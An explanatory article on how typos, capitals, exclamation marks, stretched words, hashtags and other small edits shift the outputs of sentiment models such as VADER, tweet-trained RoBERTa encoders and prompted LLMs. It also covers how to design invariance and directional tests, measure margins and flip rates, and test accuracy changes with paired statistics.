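# How small changes in spelling and punctuation shift sentiment models on social-media text, and what that does to their explanations

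## How a sentiment model scores a short post

Sentiment analysis uses software to classify the attitude a text expresses as positive, negative or neutral. Companies use it on reviews of their products, and social scientists use it on millions of posts to track the mood of a population. Social-media posts are short and loosely spelled, and their punctuation conveys some of the feeling. Adding an exclamation mark, a typo, a stretched vowel or a hashtag can change the score a model gives such a post. An *edit* is a small change of this kind made deliberately to test the model.

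A user might post "@jo_lin the new update is good!" followed by a link. Three kinds of system could label its sentiment: a word list with rules, a neural network trained on tweets, or a general chatbot-style language model prompted for a label.

### Word lists with rules

VADER (Valence Aware Dictionary and sEntiment Reasoner) is the best-known word list for social media. To build it, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten people rate each of about 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and kept just over 7,500 of them. "Good" has a rating of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. "Sucks" and its respelling "sux" are both rated −1.5, so the list itself covers some noisy spellings. Five rules then adjust the ratings for exclamation marks, capitals, degree words such as "extremely", the word "but", and negation. The size of the exclamation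 mark adjustment comes from an experiment in which 30 people rated different versions of the same tweets. Replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark raised the perceived intensity by 0.291 on average.

VADER sums the adjusted ratings and scales the sum to a "compound" score between −1 and +1, as its *About the Scoring* explains. The sample outputs in VADER's *Python Code Example* fit the formula s/√(s² + 15), where s is the sum. In the invented post, only "good" has a rating, so s is 1.9 plus about 0.29 for the exclamation mark. The compound score is therefore 0.49.

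Whether a score of 0.49 counts as positive depends on the cut-offs. Hutto and Gilbert put them at −0.05 and +0.05, which makes the post positive. The documentation gives −0.5 and +0.5 as typical values, which makes it neutral. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, uses 0.05, while *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 0.5. A second exclamation mark would lift the post past 0.5, which would change its label from neutral to positive under the 0.5 cut-off but have no effect on the label under the 0.05 cut-off. A report of a VADER test is therefore hard to interpret if it omits the cut-offs.

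### Encoders trained on tweets

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that a classifier can use. The encoders most familiar from work on tweets come from TweetEval, a benchmark of seven tweet-classification tasks. Its sentiment task has 45,389 labelled tweets for training, 2,000 for validation and 11,906 for testing. In *TWEETEVAL*, Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020) took RoBERTa, an encoder trained on general English text, and continued its training on 60 million unlabelled tweets. They then fine-tuned it, adjusting all its weights on the labelled tweets.

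The measure is macro-averaged recall, the share of each label's tweets that the model finds, averaged over the three labels. The retrained RoBERTa reached 72.6 on the test set, against 71.3 for RoBERTa without the extra tweets and 62.9 for an older classifier that counts words and character sequences. Even the best of these models missed, on average, more than a quarter of each label's tweets, so a prediction that stays the same under every edit may still be wrong.

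Cardiff NLP, a research group at Cardiff University, released an updated sentiment model in this line in 2022. According to *FinMoji* (2026), a study of financial posts, the model was trained on about 124 million tweets and then fine-tuned on TweetEval. Descriptions of the model sometimes merge these steps. For example, *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) describes it as "fine-tuned" on the 124 million tweets, though people had labelled only a small fraction of that number.

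The invented post passes through this model as follows.

**Cleaning.** The sample code on the model's documentation page, Cardiff NLP's *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Sentiment Analysis* (2022), replaces every user name with "@user" and every link with "http". The post becomes "@user the new update is good! http". The code splits the text at spaces and replaces the whole chunk, including anything attached to the name. If a tester writes "@jo_lin!!!", the code removes the exclamation marks before the model runs, so the test can't measure their effect.

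A tokenizer splits the cleaned text into tokens, the units the model works on. Common words mostly stay whole, while rarer strings, including many misspellings, break into pieces. Barbieri and colleagues found that the average tweet in a sentiment dataset had 18.9 words and symbols, which RoBERTa's tokenizer split into 26.7 tokens.

During encoding, the network gives each token a vector and updates it in each layer with information from the other tokens. By the last layer, the vector for "good" also depends on "is", the exclamation mark and "@user". An edit at one end of a post can therefore change the vectors at the other end.

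**Logits.** A final layer reduces the result to one raw score per label, called a *logit*. Suppose the logits are 2.1 for positive, 0.3 for neutral and −1.2 for negative.

**Softmax and label.** The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With logits z₁ to zₖ for k labels, the probability of label i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

For the invented post, this gives probabilities of 0.83 for positive, 0.14 for neutral and 0.03 for negative. The model assigns the label with the highest probability, which here is positive.

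### Prompted language models

A large language model (LLM) can do the same job from a plain-language instruction, without any sentiment training. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) gave nine openly downloadable LLMs the same prompt. They instructed each model to answer negative, neutral or positive in a fixed format, and included the beginning of the answer in the prompt so that the model would write the label next.

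At that point the model has a probability for every token it could write next. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can look up the probabilities of the label words and rescale them to add up to 1. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, did this with two small open models in a study of four emotions. If a label spans several tokens, their log-probabilities must first be summed or averaged. The labels' log-probabilities then serve as logits.

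A commercial model may give the tester only a word. GPT-6 Luna, the OpenAI model in the same study, returned a probability for the answer it chose but not for the alternatives, so the method can't be used with it. Several companies released "decision models" in September and October 2026 that avoid this problem by taking a question with a fixed list of options and returning a probability for each. How the closed models calculate these probabilities is not public.

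LLM services can also give different answers to the same post. Piccolo and colleagues sent the same requests to GPT-6 Luna twice and got the same answer 95.4 per cent of the time. A tester who sees a label change after a typo therefore needs to know how often labels change when the post stays the same.

### What people use in 2026

Researchers still use all three kinds of model. Smirnov and colleagues ran VADER, a Twitter RoBERTa model and their nine LLMs on posts whose writers had tagged their own mood. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026) also compares all three kinds, on product feedback, although its LLMs (GPT-4 and Claude 3 versions) are now old. *What Users Think of Generative AI* applies the Cardiff model to app-store reviews, with the stated caveat that a model trained on tweets is an imperfect fit for them.

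The evidence is mixed on whether the newest LLMs have made fine-tuned encoders obsolete. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) compared the two on Turkish texts with the usual three labels and found that fine-tuned encoders did best overall, ahead of prompted LLMs. On emotions, Piccolo and colleagues found that the best systems without task training scored about one point lower on macro-F1 (a 100-point accuracy scale) than an encoder fine-tuned on the same dataset, though their data could not exclude a gap of four or five points. These systems scored 8 to 15 points higher than encoders fine-tuned on a different dataset. So a team still has a reason to fine-tune if it has plenty of labelled posts from its own platform, and otherwise has a good reason to prompt. Testers will continue to encounter both approaches, as well as VADER, which takes very little compute to run.

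### The margin, and what labels and probabilities hide

The *margin* is the logit of the predicted label minus the logit of the runner-up. For the invented post, it is 2.1 − 0.3 = 1.8. After an edit, the margin is still the original label's logit minus the highest logit among the other labels, so a negative margin means the predicted label has changed.

A single logit is a poor measure to track because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three leaves every probability unchanged. A tester who sees only the probabilities can still recover the margin between the top two logits if the system prints enough decimals. The margin equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the highest probability to the second highest.

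With two labels, the formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin and p is the probability of the original label. Suppose an edit lowers the margin by 0.8 in each of two posts.

| Post | Margin before | Margin after | Probability before | Probability after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.62 | 0.43 | changes |
| Far from the boundary | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.98 | 0.96 | stays |

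The edit shifted the model's raw score by the same amount in both posts. A tester who counts changed labels would record one failure and one pass, and so miss one of the shifts. A tester who looks at probabilities would see a drop of about 0.20 in one post and 0.02 in the other, and might conclude that the edit barely affected the confident prediction. The second drop is smaller because the curve that converts scores to probabilities flattens near 0 and 1. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and less than 0.02 when p is 0.98.

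This matters most when someone presents a low rate of changed labels as proof that a model is robust. Readers can't tell from the labels alone whether the logits barely moved or the test posts were easy ones, with margins wide enough that even large shifts didn't change the label. In the second case, the same model would do much worse on ambivalent posts.

VADER's scaling compresses strong scores in the same way, although VADER has no logits. In its sample outputs, adding an exclamation mark to "VADER is smart, handsome, and funny" raises the score by about 0.01, from 0.8316 to 0.8439. Adding one to "The book was good", which scores 0.4404, would raise the score by about 0.05.

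Margins are also hard to compare across models because their scale differs from model to model. Piccolo and colleagues found that their fine-tuned emotion encoders were badly overconfident. They had to divide the logits by 2.8 on average to make the probabilities match how often the encoders were right. That division changes no label, but it would turn a margin of 4.0 into 1.4, and the probabilities in the second row of the table would become 0.81 before the edit and 0.76 after. So whether a shift of 0.8 is large depends on the margins that the same model usually produces.

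### Attributions and three ways to judge them

An *attribution* explains a single prediction by scoring how much each word or token contributed to it. For the invented post, it might give "good" 0.7, the exclamation mark 0.2 and everything else close to zero. VADER needs no extra step to produce these scores, because before scaling it only adds the rating of "good" and the bonus for the exclamation mark. An encoder doesn't compute a separate contribution for each token, so analysts have to estimate the scores with one of several methods.

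Developers want attributions for debugging. If "@user" gets the highest score, the model has probably learned a coincidental pattern in its training tweets. An auditor may want attributions to check whether dialect spellings shift a post's score towards "negative". A platform that hides a post may owe its author a justification, and a highlighted word is the easiest one to provide.

*Explanation stability* is how similar a model's attributions are before and after an edit that keeps the meaning. *Faithfulness* is how far an explanation reflects what the model used, and *plausibility* is how far it agrees with the words that people mark as important. An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the others. For example, a method could ignore the encoder and highlight whichever word has the strongest rating in VADER's list. Most readers would find its choices plausible, and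 they would be stable because an extra full stop would never change them. But the method would be useless for debugging, because nothing in its explanations comes from the model. If an encoder does rely on the exclamation mark, a faithful attribution will seem implausible to a reader. And if an edit makes the encoder rely on different tokens, a faithful attribution has to change too.

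## Choosing the edits and measuring the shift

A change in a sentiment score after an edit is a fault only if the edit should not have changed the score. Before running the model, a tester therefore has to decide how each kind of edit should affect the score. Deciding afterwards is risky because it is easy to justify almost any shift after seeing it.

### Edits that should change nothing

Typos, links, user names and stray characters shouldn't affect the sentiment of a post. People who read "no thakns" understand "no thanks", and a post that praises an airline still praises it with a random link at the end. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses both edits in CheckList, a method for testing language software using only its inputs and outputs. *NRC-Canada* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and Zhu, 2013) had already built the same assumption into a classifier that won a competition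 on tweet sentiment. The classifier replaced every link with one placeholder and every user name with another before extracting features.

Some typos change the meaning. Swapping two neighbouring letters turns "sacred" into "scared", and a model that then gives a more negative score is behaving correctly. A simple safeguard is to discard any typo that produces another dictionary word.

Typos can also be so heavy that people can't read the post, in which case a model's failure to label it proves little. *Catch Me If You Can* (Dogan, Altun and colleagues, 2021) edited tweets to mislead models that detect stance, meaning whether a tweet is for or against something such as legal abortion. Its results don't carry over directly to sentiment, but it used the same kind of edits. Two of the researchers read 140 automatically edited tweets and called a tweet unreadable if either of them failed to identify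 a word. Shuffling the letters inside two words, or inside four, made two of five tweets unreadable in each case. Those samples are small, but the examples are convincing, such as "bkaenr" for "banker" and "polepe" for "people".

The edit also has to reach the model. One of CheckList's typo examples changes "@JetBlue" to "@JeBtlue". The sample code for the Cardiff model replaces both spellings with "@user", so the model would pass that test without receiving the typo. A tester should save the cleaned text and separately count posts whose cleaned text is the same before and after the edit.

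### Edits that strengthen a feeling

Capitals and exclamation marks are different because readers respond to them. The evidence comes from the experiment behind VADER's rules, in which Hutto and Gilbert took 30 tweets and wrote six to ten versions of each, changing only the punctuation, the capitals or the degree words. "Yay. Another good phone interview." became "YAY. Another GOOD phone interview." in one version and "Yay!! Another good phone interview!!" in another. They mixed the 200 resulting tweets with 800 ordinary ones, and 30 people rated the intensity of all 1,000.

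| Change | Average rise in intensity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop or nothing → "!" | 0.291 | 0.261 to 0.322 |
| "!" → "!!" | 0.215 | 0.188 to 0.241 |
| "!!" → "!!!" | 0.208 | 0.178 to 0.239 |
| Sentiment words in capitals | 0.733 | 0.682 to 0.784 |
| Degree word such as "extremely" added | 0.293 | 0.227 to 0.360 |

Capitals had about two and a half times the effect of the first exclamation mark. Writing "GOOD" in "The update is good" raises VADER's compound score from 0.44 to 0.56. The capitals rule applies only when other words in the post are in lower case, so a test that puts the whole post in capitals doesn't measure its effect.

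The exclamation mark strengthened the feeling already in a tweet, making positive tweets more positive and negative tweets more negative by the same amount. Hutto and Gilbert found their rules by studying the 400 most positive and 400 most negative tweets in a sample of 10,000, as ranked by another sentiment program. The rules are of little use for a neutral post such as "The meeting is at 3", which has no feeling to strengthen.

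Stretched words often strengthen a feeling too, though the evidence is less direct. In *Cooooooooooooooollllllllllllll!!!!!!!!!!!!!! Using Word Lengthening to Detect Sentiment in Microblogs*, Brody and Diakopoulos (2011) found at least one stretched word in 17.44 per cent of half a million tweets. They reduced every run of a repeated letter to a single letter, grouped the words that became identical, and treated the most common original spelling in each group as the normal one. "Nice", for example, had 76 spellings. Words from a standard sentiment list had 2.41 spellings on average, compared with 1.79 for other words.

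So writers tend to stretch words that carry feeling. Brody and Diakopoulos did not ask people to rate the same post with and without the stretch, so their study does not show how much stronger the stretched word seems to a reader. *StretchVADER* (Jokhio, 2024), a thesis that adds a score for stretching to VADER, does not show this either. Jokhio used the new score to label the tweets and then trained classifiers to predict those labels. The best classifier was 91.24 per cent accurate, which shows that it could reproduce the score but not that the score matches human judgement.

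Stretching a word doesn't always change its meaning in the same way either. Gray, Danforth and Dodds (2019), in *Hahahahaha, Duuuuude, Yeeessss!*, note that "huuuuuge" strengthens the word while "suuuuure" can signal sarcasm. A tester can count "goooood" as a strengthening edit with some confidence, but should treat "suuuuure" as doubtful.

Gray and colleagues also measured how people stretch words in a random tenth of the tweets sent between 2008 and 2016. "Goal" was about 100 times as common as its most common stretched form. People who stretched it usually added several letters rather than one, mostly to the "o" and hardly ever to the "g". "Goooal" is therefore a realistic edit, unlike "gggoal", while "gooal" looks more like a typo. Brody and Diakopoulos similarly kept a group of spellings only if at least one had the same letter three times in a row, which excluded misspellings such as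 "committe".

How a model should respond to emphasis depends on what its score means. VADER measures intensity, so it should give "GOOD" a higher score than "good". A three-label classifier should label both versions positive, so an unchanged margin after the edit is weak evidence of a fault, though a smaller margin is much stronger evidence. Emphasis matters most for posts near the boundary between neutral and positive, where it can change a reader's judgement from one to the other and a model that ignores it will get some labels wrong.

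Overall scores are a poor guide to whether a model handles emphasis. Mohammad and colleagues gave their classifier features for emoticons, capitalised words, hashtags, stretched words and runs of exclamation or question marks. They then removed these features and retrained it. The F-score, which combines the share of a label's posts that the model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label, rose from 69.02 to 69.16 on tweets and fell from 68.46 to 68.28 on text messages. They suggest that other features, such as short sequences of characters, probably already captured the same information. The scores can't confirm this, since they would also barely change if emphasis seldom decided a post's label. Editing individual posts is a more direct test of how a model handles emphasis.

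### Edits that can go either way

A hashtag can name a topic or express a feeling. To build a list of sentiment words, Mohammad and colleagues collected 775,000 tweets with hashtags that express a feeling, such as #excellent and #terrible, and used the hashtag as the tweet's label. Adding #terrible to a post should clearly change its score, but adding #monday probably shouldn't.

Removing a hashtag can take out part of the sentence. One tweet that Dogan and colleagues edited accused companies of "acting with negligence to #ecocide". Without the hashtag, the sentence is incomplete and the accusation loses its most serious word. Of the seven automatic edits in their check of 140 tweets, only removing hashtags and adding spaces inside words changed the meaning. Adding a space inside a word therefore belongs with the doubtful edits, unlike adding an extra space between words.

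Full stops mark grammar and sometimes convey emotion. Hutto and Gilbert's comparison used the same baseline for a full stop and no punctuation, so VADER's rules don't cover the difference. Some readers may still find "Fine." curter than "Fine". In the middle of a post, a full stop can limit what a negation covers. Mohammad and colleagues' classifier marks every word after "not" as negated until the next punctuation mark. Deleting the full stop from "not now. great update" therefore makes the classifier treat "great" as negated. A full stop at the end of a post has no such effect, because no words follow it.

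Emoji and emoticons vary even more. VADER rates the frowning emoticon ":(" at −2.2, nearly as negative as "horrible". Adding it to "The update is good" lowers the compound score from 0.44 to −0.08. The writer might be sarcastic, or might be sorry that a rival's update is good. A coffee-cup emoji in the same place may add nothing.

| Edit | Example | Expected effect | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
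| Typo | "thanks" → "thakns" | None, unless it makes another word | Invariance test |
| Link or user name added | "good" → "good @pi9QDK" | None | Invariance test |
| Stray character | "good" → "good ~" | None | Invariance test |
| Capitals on a sentiment word | "good" → "GOOD" | Stronger feeling | Directional test |
| Repeated exclamation marks | "good!" → "good!!!" | Stronger feeling, if there is one | Directional test |
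| Stretched sentiment word | "good" → "goooood" | Usually a stronger feeling | Directional test after a check by people |
| Hashtag added or removed | "#terrible" added | Depends on the hashtag | Relabel first |
| Final full stop | "Fine" → "Fine." | Depends on the reader | Relabel first |
| Emoji or emoticon | ":(" added | Depends on the symbol and the post | Relabel first |

### CheckList's three kinds of test

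Ribeiro and colleagues organise CheckList as a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation or typos, and the columns are three kinds of test.

A *minimum functionality test* checks a model on simple, unedited examples with known labels. For example, the model should label "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." as positive. Templates make these tests easy to write. With three negations, four positive verbs and five nouns, the pattern "I [negation] [verb] the [noun]" produces 60 sentences. Running some of these tests first makes sense, since a model that mislabels plain sentences isn't much use even if its predictions stay the same under edits.

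An *invariance test* makes an edit that should leave the prediction unchanged, such as adding the random user name "@pi9QDK" to the tweet "@JetBlue that selfie was extreme." The model fails if its prediction changes. The tester doesn't need to know whether the tweet was positive or negative, so the test works on unlabelled posts.

A *directional test* makes an edit that should move the score in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to "@USAirways your service sucks." should not make the score more positive. The model fails only if the score rises by more than 0.1. This test doesn't need labels either, because "You are lame." is negative whatever comes before it.

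Directional tests need two changes before they suit capitals and exclamation marks. First, the tester needs a label for the original post, because an exclamation mark raises the score of a positive post and lowers the score of a negative one. Using the model's own prediction instead would check only whether the model is consistent with itself. Second, CheckList's rule fails a model only if its score moves the wrong way, so a model that ignores capitals would pass. To catch this in a system that measures intensity, the test has to require a minimum movement in the right direction, which the tester must choose in advance.

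If the score is a probability, a tolerance of 0.1 is also looser when the model is confident, because probabilities barely move there. Setting the tolerance on the margin avoids this.

The method also works on prompted models. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, ran CheckList's sentiment tests on several LLMs and tried adding written rules to the prompt, such as one stating that nationality is irrelevant to sentiment. The prompt is therefore part of what is being tested, and it has to stay identical for the original and edited posts. Luz de Araujo and Roth averaged the pass rates from the separate tests. An average like this needs to be reported with the separate rates, because a model that gets every post right in nine tests and every post wrong in the tenth still scores 90 per cent.

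### Having people relabel the edited posts

The best evidence about the doubtful edits is how people read the edited post. The tester draws a sample, asks several people to label each version, and compares the majority labels. No rater should see both versions of the same post, because the original would give away the meaning of the edited one. If the majority label stays the same, the post can go into an invariance test. If it changes, the new label becomes the right answer for the edited version.

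People are inconsistent too. Hutto and Gilbert compared individual raters with the average of 20 raters on whether tweets were positive, negative or neutral, and the individuals reached an F-score of only 0.84. Some labels will therefore change between two rounds of rating even if nobody edits the posts. A second group of raters should label the unedited posts to show how often this happens. If the majority label changes for 12 of 100 edited posts and 10 of 100 unedited posts, there is little evidence that the edits altered the meaning.

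Hutto and Gilbert's quality checks are worth copying. Their raters had to pass a reading test and a training session. Each batch of 25 items included five with known ratings, and the researchers discarded the whole batch if a rater was far off on three or more of the five.

Dogan and colleagues used a quicker method and checked the edited tweets themselves. But researchers who know what a tweet used to say may find its garbled version easier to understand than a stranger would. The team also counted unreadable tweets as unchanged in meaning, reasoning that anyone who managed to read them would get the original sense. Outside raters who see only the edited version avoid both problems.

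The results also depend on who makes the edits. Three of the researchers applied the same methods by hand to the same 82 tweets, each choosing which words to change. Their edits made BERT, an older encoder, misclassify 46, 51 and 41 tweets that it had classified correctly before. A script with published settings removes this source of variation and lets others repeat the test.

### Four measures of the shift

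The *change in margin* is the most sensitive measure. If m is the margin for the original label, the change for one post is

Δm = m(edited post) − m(original post)

A negative value means the edit weakened the original label. Averaging the values can mislead, because shifts of +0.8 in half the posts and −0.8 in the other half average to zero. The median absolute shift avoids this cancellation. A report should also give the share of posts whose margin fell and, for scale, the model's usual margin.

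The *prediction flip rate* is the share of posts whose predicted label changes after an edit. It depends on how close the posts were to the model's decision boundary as well as on the edit, but it requires no human labels and works with systems that return only a predicted label, without a score.

The *directional error* is the share of posts whose score moves the wrong way by more than the tolerance. It applies only to edits with an expected direction.

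The *accuracy change* is the accuracy on the edited posts minus the accuracy on the originals. It requires a correct label for every post, and some edits also require a new label for the edited version. Most users care about this figure, but it also misses the most changes in the model's predictions, because mistakes that an edit creates can offset mistakes that it corrects.

Dogan and colleagues removed hashtags by hand in 57 trials with a Twitter version of RoBERTa. The edit made a right answer wrong in 9 per cent of the trials and a wrong answer right in 5 per cent. These changes partly cancelled out, so accuracy fell by about 4 points even though at least 14 per cent of the labels changed. The share of changed labels may be higher, because the task had three labels and a wrong answer could change to a different wrong answer.

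A test that starts only with posts the model labels correctly cannot show edits turning wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy can only fall. Dogan and colleagues therefore added randomly chosen tweets to their first sample, in which BERT had labeled every tweet correctly.

### Testing a change in accuracy

Suppose a two-label model gets 800 of 1,000 posts right. After an edit, it gets 35 of those 800 wrong and 25 of the other 200 right.

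| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 765 | 35 |
| Wrong before the edit | 25 | 175 |

The model now gets 790 of the 1,000 posts right, so accuracy has fallen from 80 to 79 per cent. With two labels, every flip either creates or corrects a mistake. Here, 35 flips created mistakes and 25 corrected them, so the flip rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6 per cent.

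The tester needs a paired test, which compares each post with its own edited version, to judge whether the fall in accuracy could be due to chance. An unpaired test would treat the two accuracy figures as coming from different sets of posts. This would raise the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the difference, from 0.8 points to about 1.8.

McNemar's test is the usual paired test for right and wrong answers. It ignores the 940 posts where nothing changed and asks whether the other 60 divide evenly between the two kinds of change. If b is the number of right answers that became wrong and c the number of wrong answers that became right, the statistic is

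(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The 1 is a continuity correction, which accounts for posts coming in whole numbers. Here the statistic is (10 − 1)² / 60 = 1.35, below the 3.84 it would have to exceed to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The p-value is about 0.25, so an edit that creates and corrects mistakes equally often would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

McNemar's test can't show that a model is stable, because it only checks whether flips from right to wrong are balanced by flips from wrong to right. A model can flip often in both directions and still be balanced. The next table compares three invented models that each lose 1 point of accuracy on 1,000 posts.

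| Model | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | Flip rate | McNemar's statistic | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 1.4% | 5.79 | yes |
| B | 35 | 25 | 6% | 1.35 | no |
| C | 160 | 150 | 31% | 0.26 | no |

Model A changes its answers far less often than the other two, yet it is the only one with a significant change in accuracy. Model C changes its answer on nearly a third of the posts but has the smallest test statistic. A reader who took "no significant change in accuracy" as a sign of robustness would therefore rank the three models in reverse order of robustness.

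Sample size causes a second problem. For model B, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the accuracy change runs from about −2.5 to +0.5 points, so the data can't rule out a loss that some users would consider serious. To claim that accuracy is stable, a tester should choose the largest acceptable loss in advance and show that the whole interval stays within it. That claim would not cover the flip rate, which needs its own interval, roughly 4.5 to 7.5 per cent for model B.

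Other paired tests work on the same principle, including the randomised test that Luz de Araujo and Roth used to compare prompts. It swaps the two results at random within each pair, thousands of times, and counts how often the swaps produce a difference as large as the observed one. It can handle margins and F-scores as well as right and wrong answers.

All of these tests assume that the pairs are independent. Dogan and colleagues made 738 edited versions from 82 tweets, and the nine versions of each tweet are likely to succeed or fail together. Treating them as 738 separate posts would make the evidence look stronger than it is. One solution is to give each original post a single result, such as the share of its versions that flipped.

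### Running the unedited posts twice

Some labels change between runs even when the post is unedited, as Piccolo and colleagues found with GPT-6 Luna. The tester therefore has to run the unedited posts through the model twice, with the same prompt and settings, and measure the share of labels that change.

An encoder on the tester's own machine should return the same logits when run twice on the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. If it doesn't, something in the set-up is wrong and needs fixing before the test continues. With an online service, some variation may be unavoidable. If the service stores its answers and returns them for identical requests, the repeat run will make the model look steadier than it is.

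Suppose that an edit flips 60 of 1,000 posts and the repeat run flips 46, with 30 posts flipping both times. Then 30 flip only after the edit and 16 only in the repeat run. An edit with no effect would be equivalent to another repeat run, so McNemar's test can compare the two. The statistic is (14 − 1)² / 46 = 3.67, just short of the 3.84 threshold. Most of the 6 per cent flip rate after the edit may therefore come from the service's own variation. The result doesn't prove that the edit is harmless, for the same reasons as before. Running each version several times and comparing the majority labels would reduce the noise.

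## What tests of predictions have found

In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList on three commercial sentiment services and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. Two of their invariance tests made very small edits to tweets addressed to airlines. One swapped two neighbouring letters, and the other added a random link or user name. Each test's failure rate is its prediction flip rate.

| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
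|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Random link or user name added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |

All five models changed their labels more often after an added link or user name than after a typo, even though most readers would skip over either addition. Amazon's service changed its label for about a quarter of the tweets. The companies have had six years to change their services, so these figures may not apply to the current versions.

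BERT and RoBERTa had the lowest flip rates for typos, but they mislabelled most neutral sentences, such as "The company is Australian." BERT got 94.6 per cent of them wrong and RoBERTa 81.8 per cent, while no commercial service got more than 7.6 per cent wrong. A model that rarely predicts "neutral" has fewer chances to flip between neutral and another label, which may explain some of this stability. Negation was a much bigger problem than typos. Every model except RoBERTa failed at least 84 per cent of the time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

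### Heavier typos

Dogan and colleagues tested much heavier damage to text in their study of stance detection. They compared BERT with Twitter-RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model trained on 58 million tweets, and expected Twitter-RoBERTa to cope better because tweets contain many typos. The next table shows how often their manual edits turned a right answer into a wrong one.

| Edit by hand | Trials | BERT | Twitter-RoBERTa |
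|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters or short forms, such as "w0men" | 126 | 33% | 23% |
| Letters shuffled inside a word | 90 | 33% | 19% |
| Space added inside a word | 84 | 30% | 21% |
| Space between words removed | 48 | 6% | 13% |

Twitter-RoBERTa did better on three of the four edits, but the comparison was biased against BERT. The team had developed the edits by trying to make BERT mislabel tweets. Part of the sample also consisted of tweets that BERT had labelled correctly, so BERT started with more correct labels that the edits could change (85 per cent of the tweets, against 79 per cent for Twitter-RoBERTa).

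The team then ran a script on all 1,249 tweets in the test set, altering the four words in each that were closest in meaning to the topic, such as abortion. Look-alike characters, added spaces and shuffled letters lowered BERT's F1 score by 28, 27 and 23 per cent respectively, and Twitter-RoBERTa's by 20, 25 and 20 per cent. Dogan and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between the models. Twitter-RoBERTa's score fell somewhat less with each type of edit, but the test compared the large version of BERT with the smaller "base" version of Twitter-RoBERTa, so it can't isolate the effect of training on tweets.

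The broadest evidence on how typos affect prompted language models comes from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in up to 12 languages. The study's software imitates keyboard slips by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adding or dropping a letter, or swapping two letters typed by different hands. The number of typos equals 10, 40 or 70 per cent of the number of words, so a 19-word tweet gets about two at the lowest setting.

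The tasks did not include sentiment analysis. The closest was language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen's inference score hardly changed at the 10 per cent setting. On school-level maths problems, its score fell from about 40 without typos to about 27 at the 70 per cent setting. Zhao and colleagues concluded that typos harm classification less than reasoning.

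That difference arises partly because guessing among three labels scores about 33 per cent, whereas guessing the answer to a maths problem scores close to zero. As the typo setting rose from 10 to 70 per cent, one Gemma model, tested in four languages, fell from 55.8 to 43.2 on inference and from 53.8 to 38.8 on maths. It lost more than half of its lead over guessing on inference and about 28 per cent of its score on maths, so classification was the more fragile task by this measure.

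Larger models weren't always less affected by noise. At the 10 per cent setting, the small, medium and large Gemma models lost 9.9, 5.7 and 3.7 per cent of their average score across tasks, but the corresponding Qwen models lost 5.7, 8.2 and 5.7 per cent. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not narrow the gap between clean and noisy text. The largest models in the study had only 12 or 13 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how the leading commercial models of 2026 would perform.

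### Punctuation and stop words

Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022), in *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms*, tested models trained on one version of the TweetEval sentiment data and used on another. Their basic cleaning removed punctuation and other special characters, expanded contractions and put everything in lower case. A stronger version also removed stop words, very common words such as "an", "of" and "the". The table gives BERT's accuracy.

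| Training tweets | Test tweets | Basic cleaning | Stop words also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 68.26% | 68.13% |
| Raw | Cleaned | 67.14% | 64.29% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 67.19% | 64.97% |
| Cleaned | Raw | 67.44% | 65.42% |

The model trained on raw tweets lost 1.1 points, falling to 67.14, when the test tweets had no punctuation or capitals. A model trained and tested on tweets cleaned this way scored 67.19, so the mismatch between training and test data had almost no effect on accuracy here. The loss probably came from removing the information that punctuation and capitals carry, which is worth about a point. Miyajiwala and colleagues instead read losses like this as evidence that BERT is sensitive to small changes in its input.

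Removing stop words as well lowered the accuracy of the model trained on raw tweets by 3.8 points. Most of that loss again appeared even when the training and test data matched. Removing words like "of" is unlikely to explain a loss that large, but many standard stop-word lists also include "not". Removing "not" can reverse a post's meaning, so this edit doesn't belong in an invariance test unless the list excludes negations.

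A mismatch between training and test data mattered far more on a set of short factual questions. When the test questions had their stop words removed, BERT's accuracy was 85.6 per cent if the training questions had also had theirs removed, and 48.8 per cent if it had trained on the raw questions.

Small differences in the table may not reflect real effects, because entries for the same condition can differ. The two entries in its first row both describe training and testing on raw tweets, but they differ by 0.13 points. For one of the older networks in the study, the two equivalent entries differ by almost 0.8 points, close to the apparent effect of punctuation on BERT.

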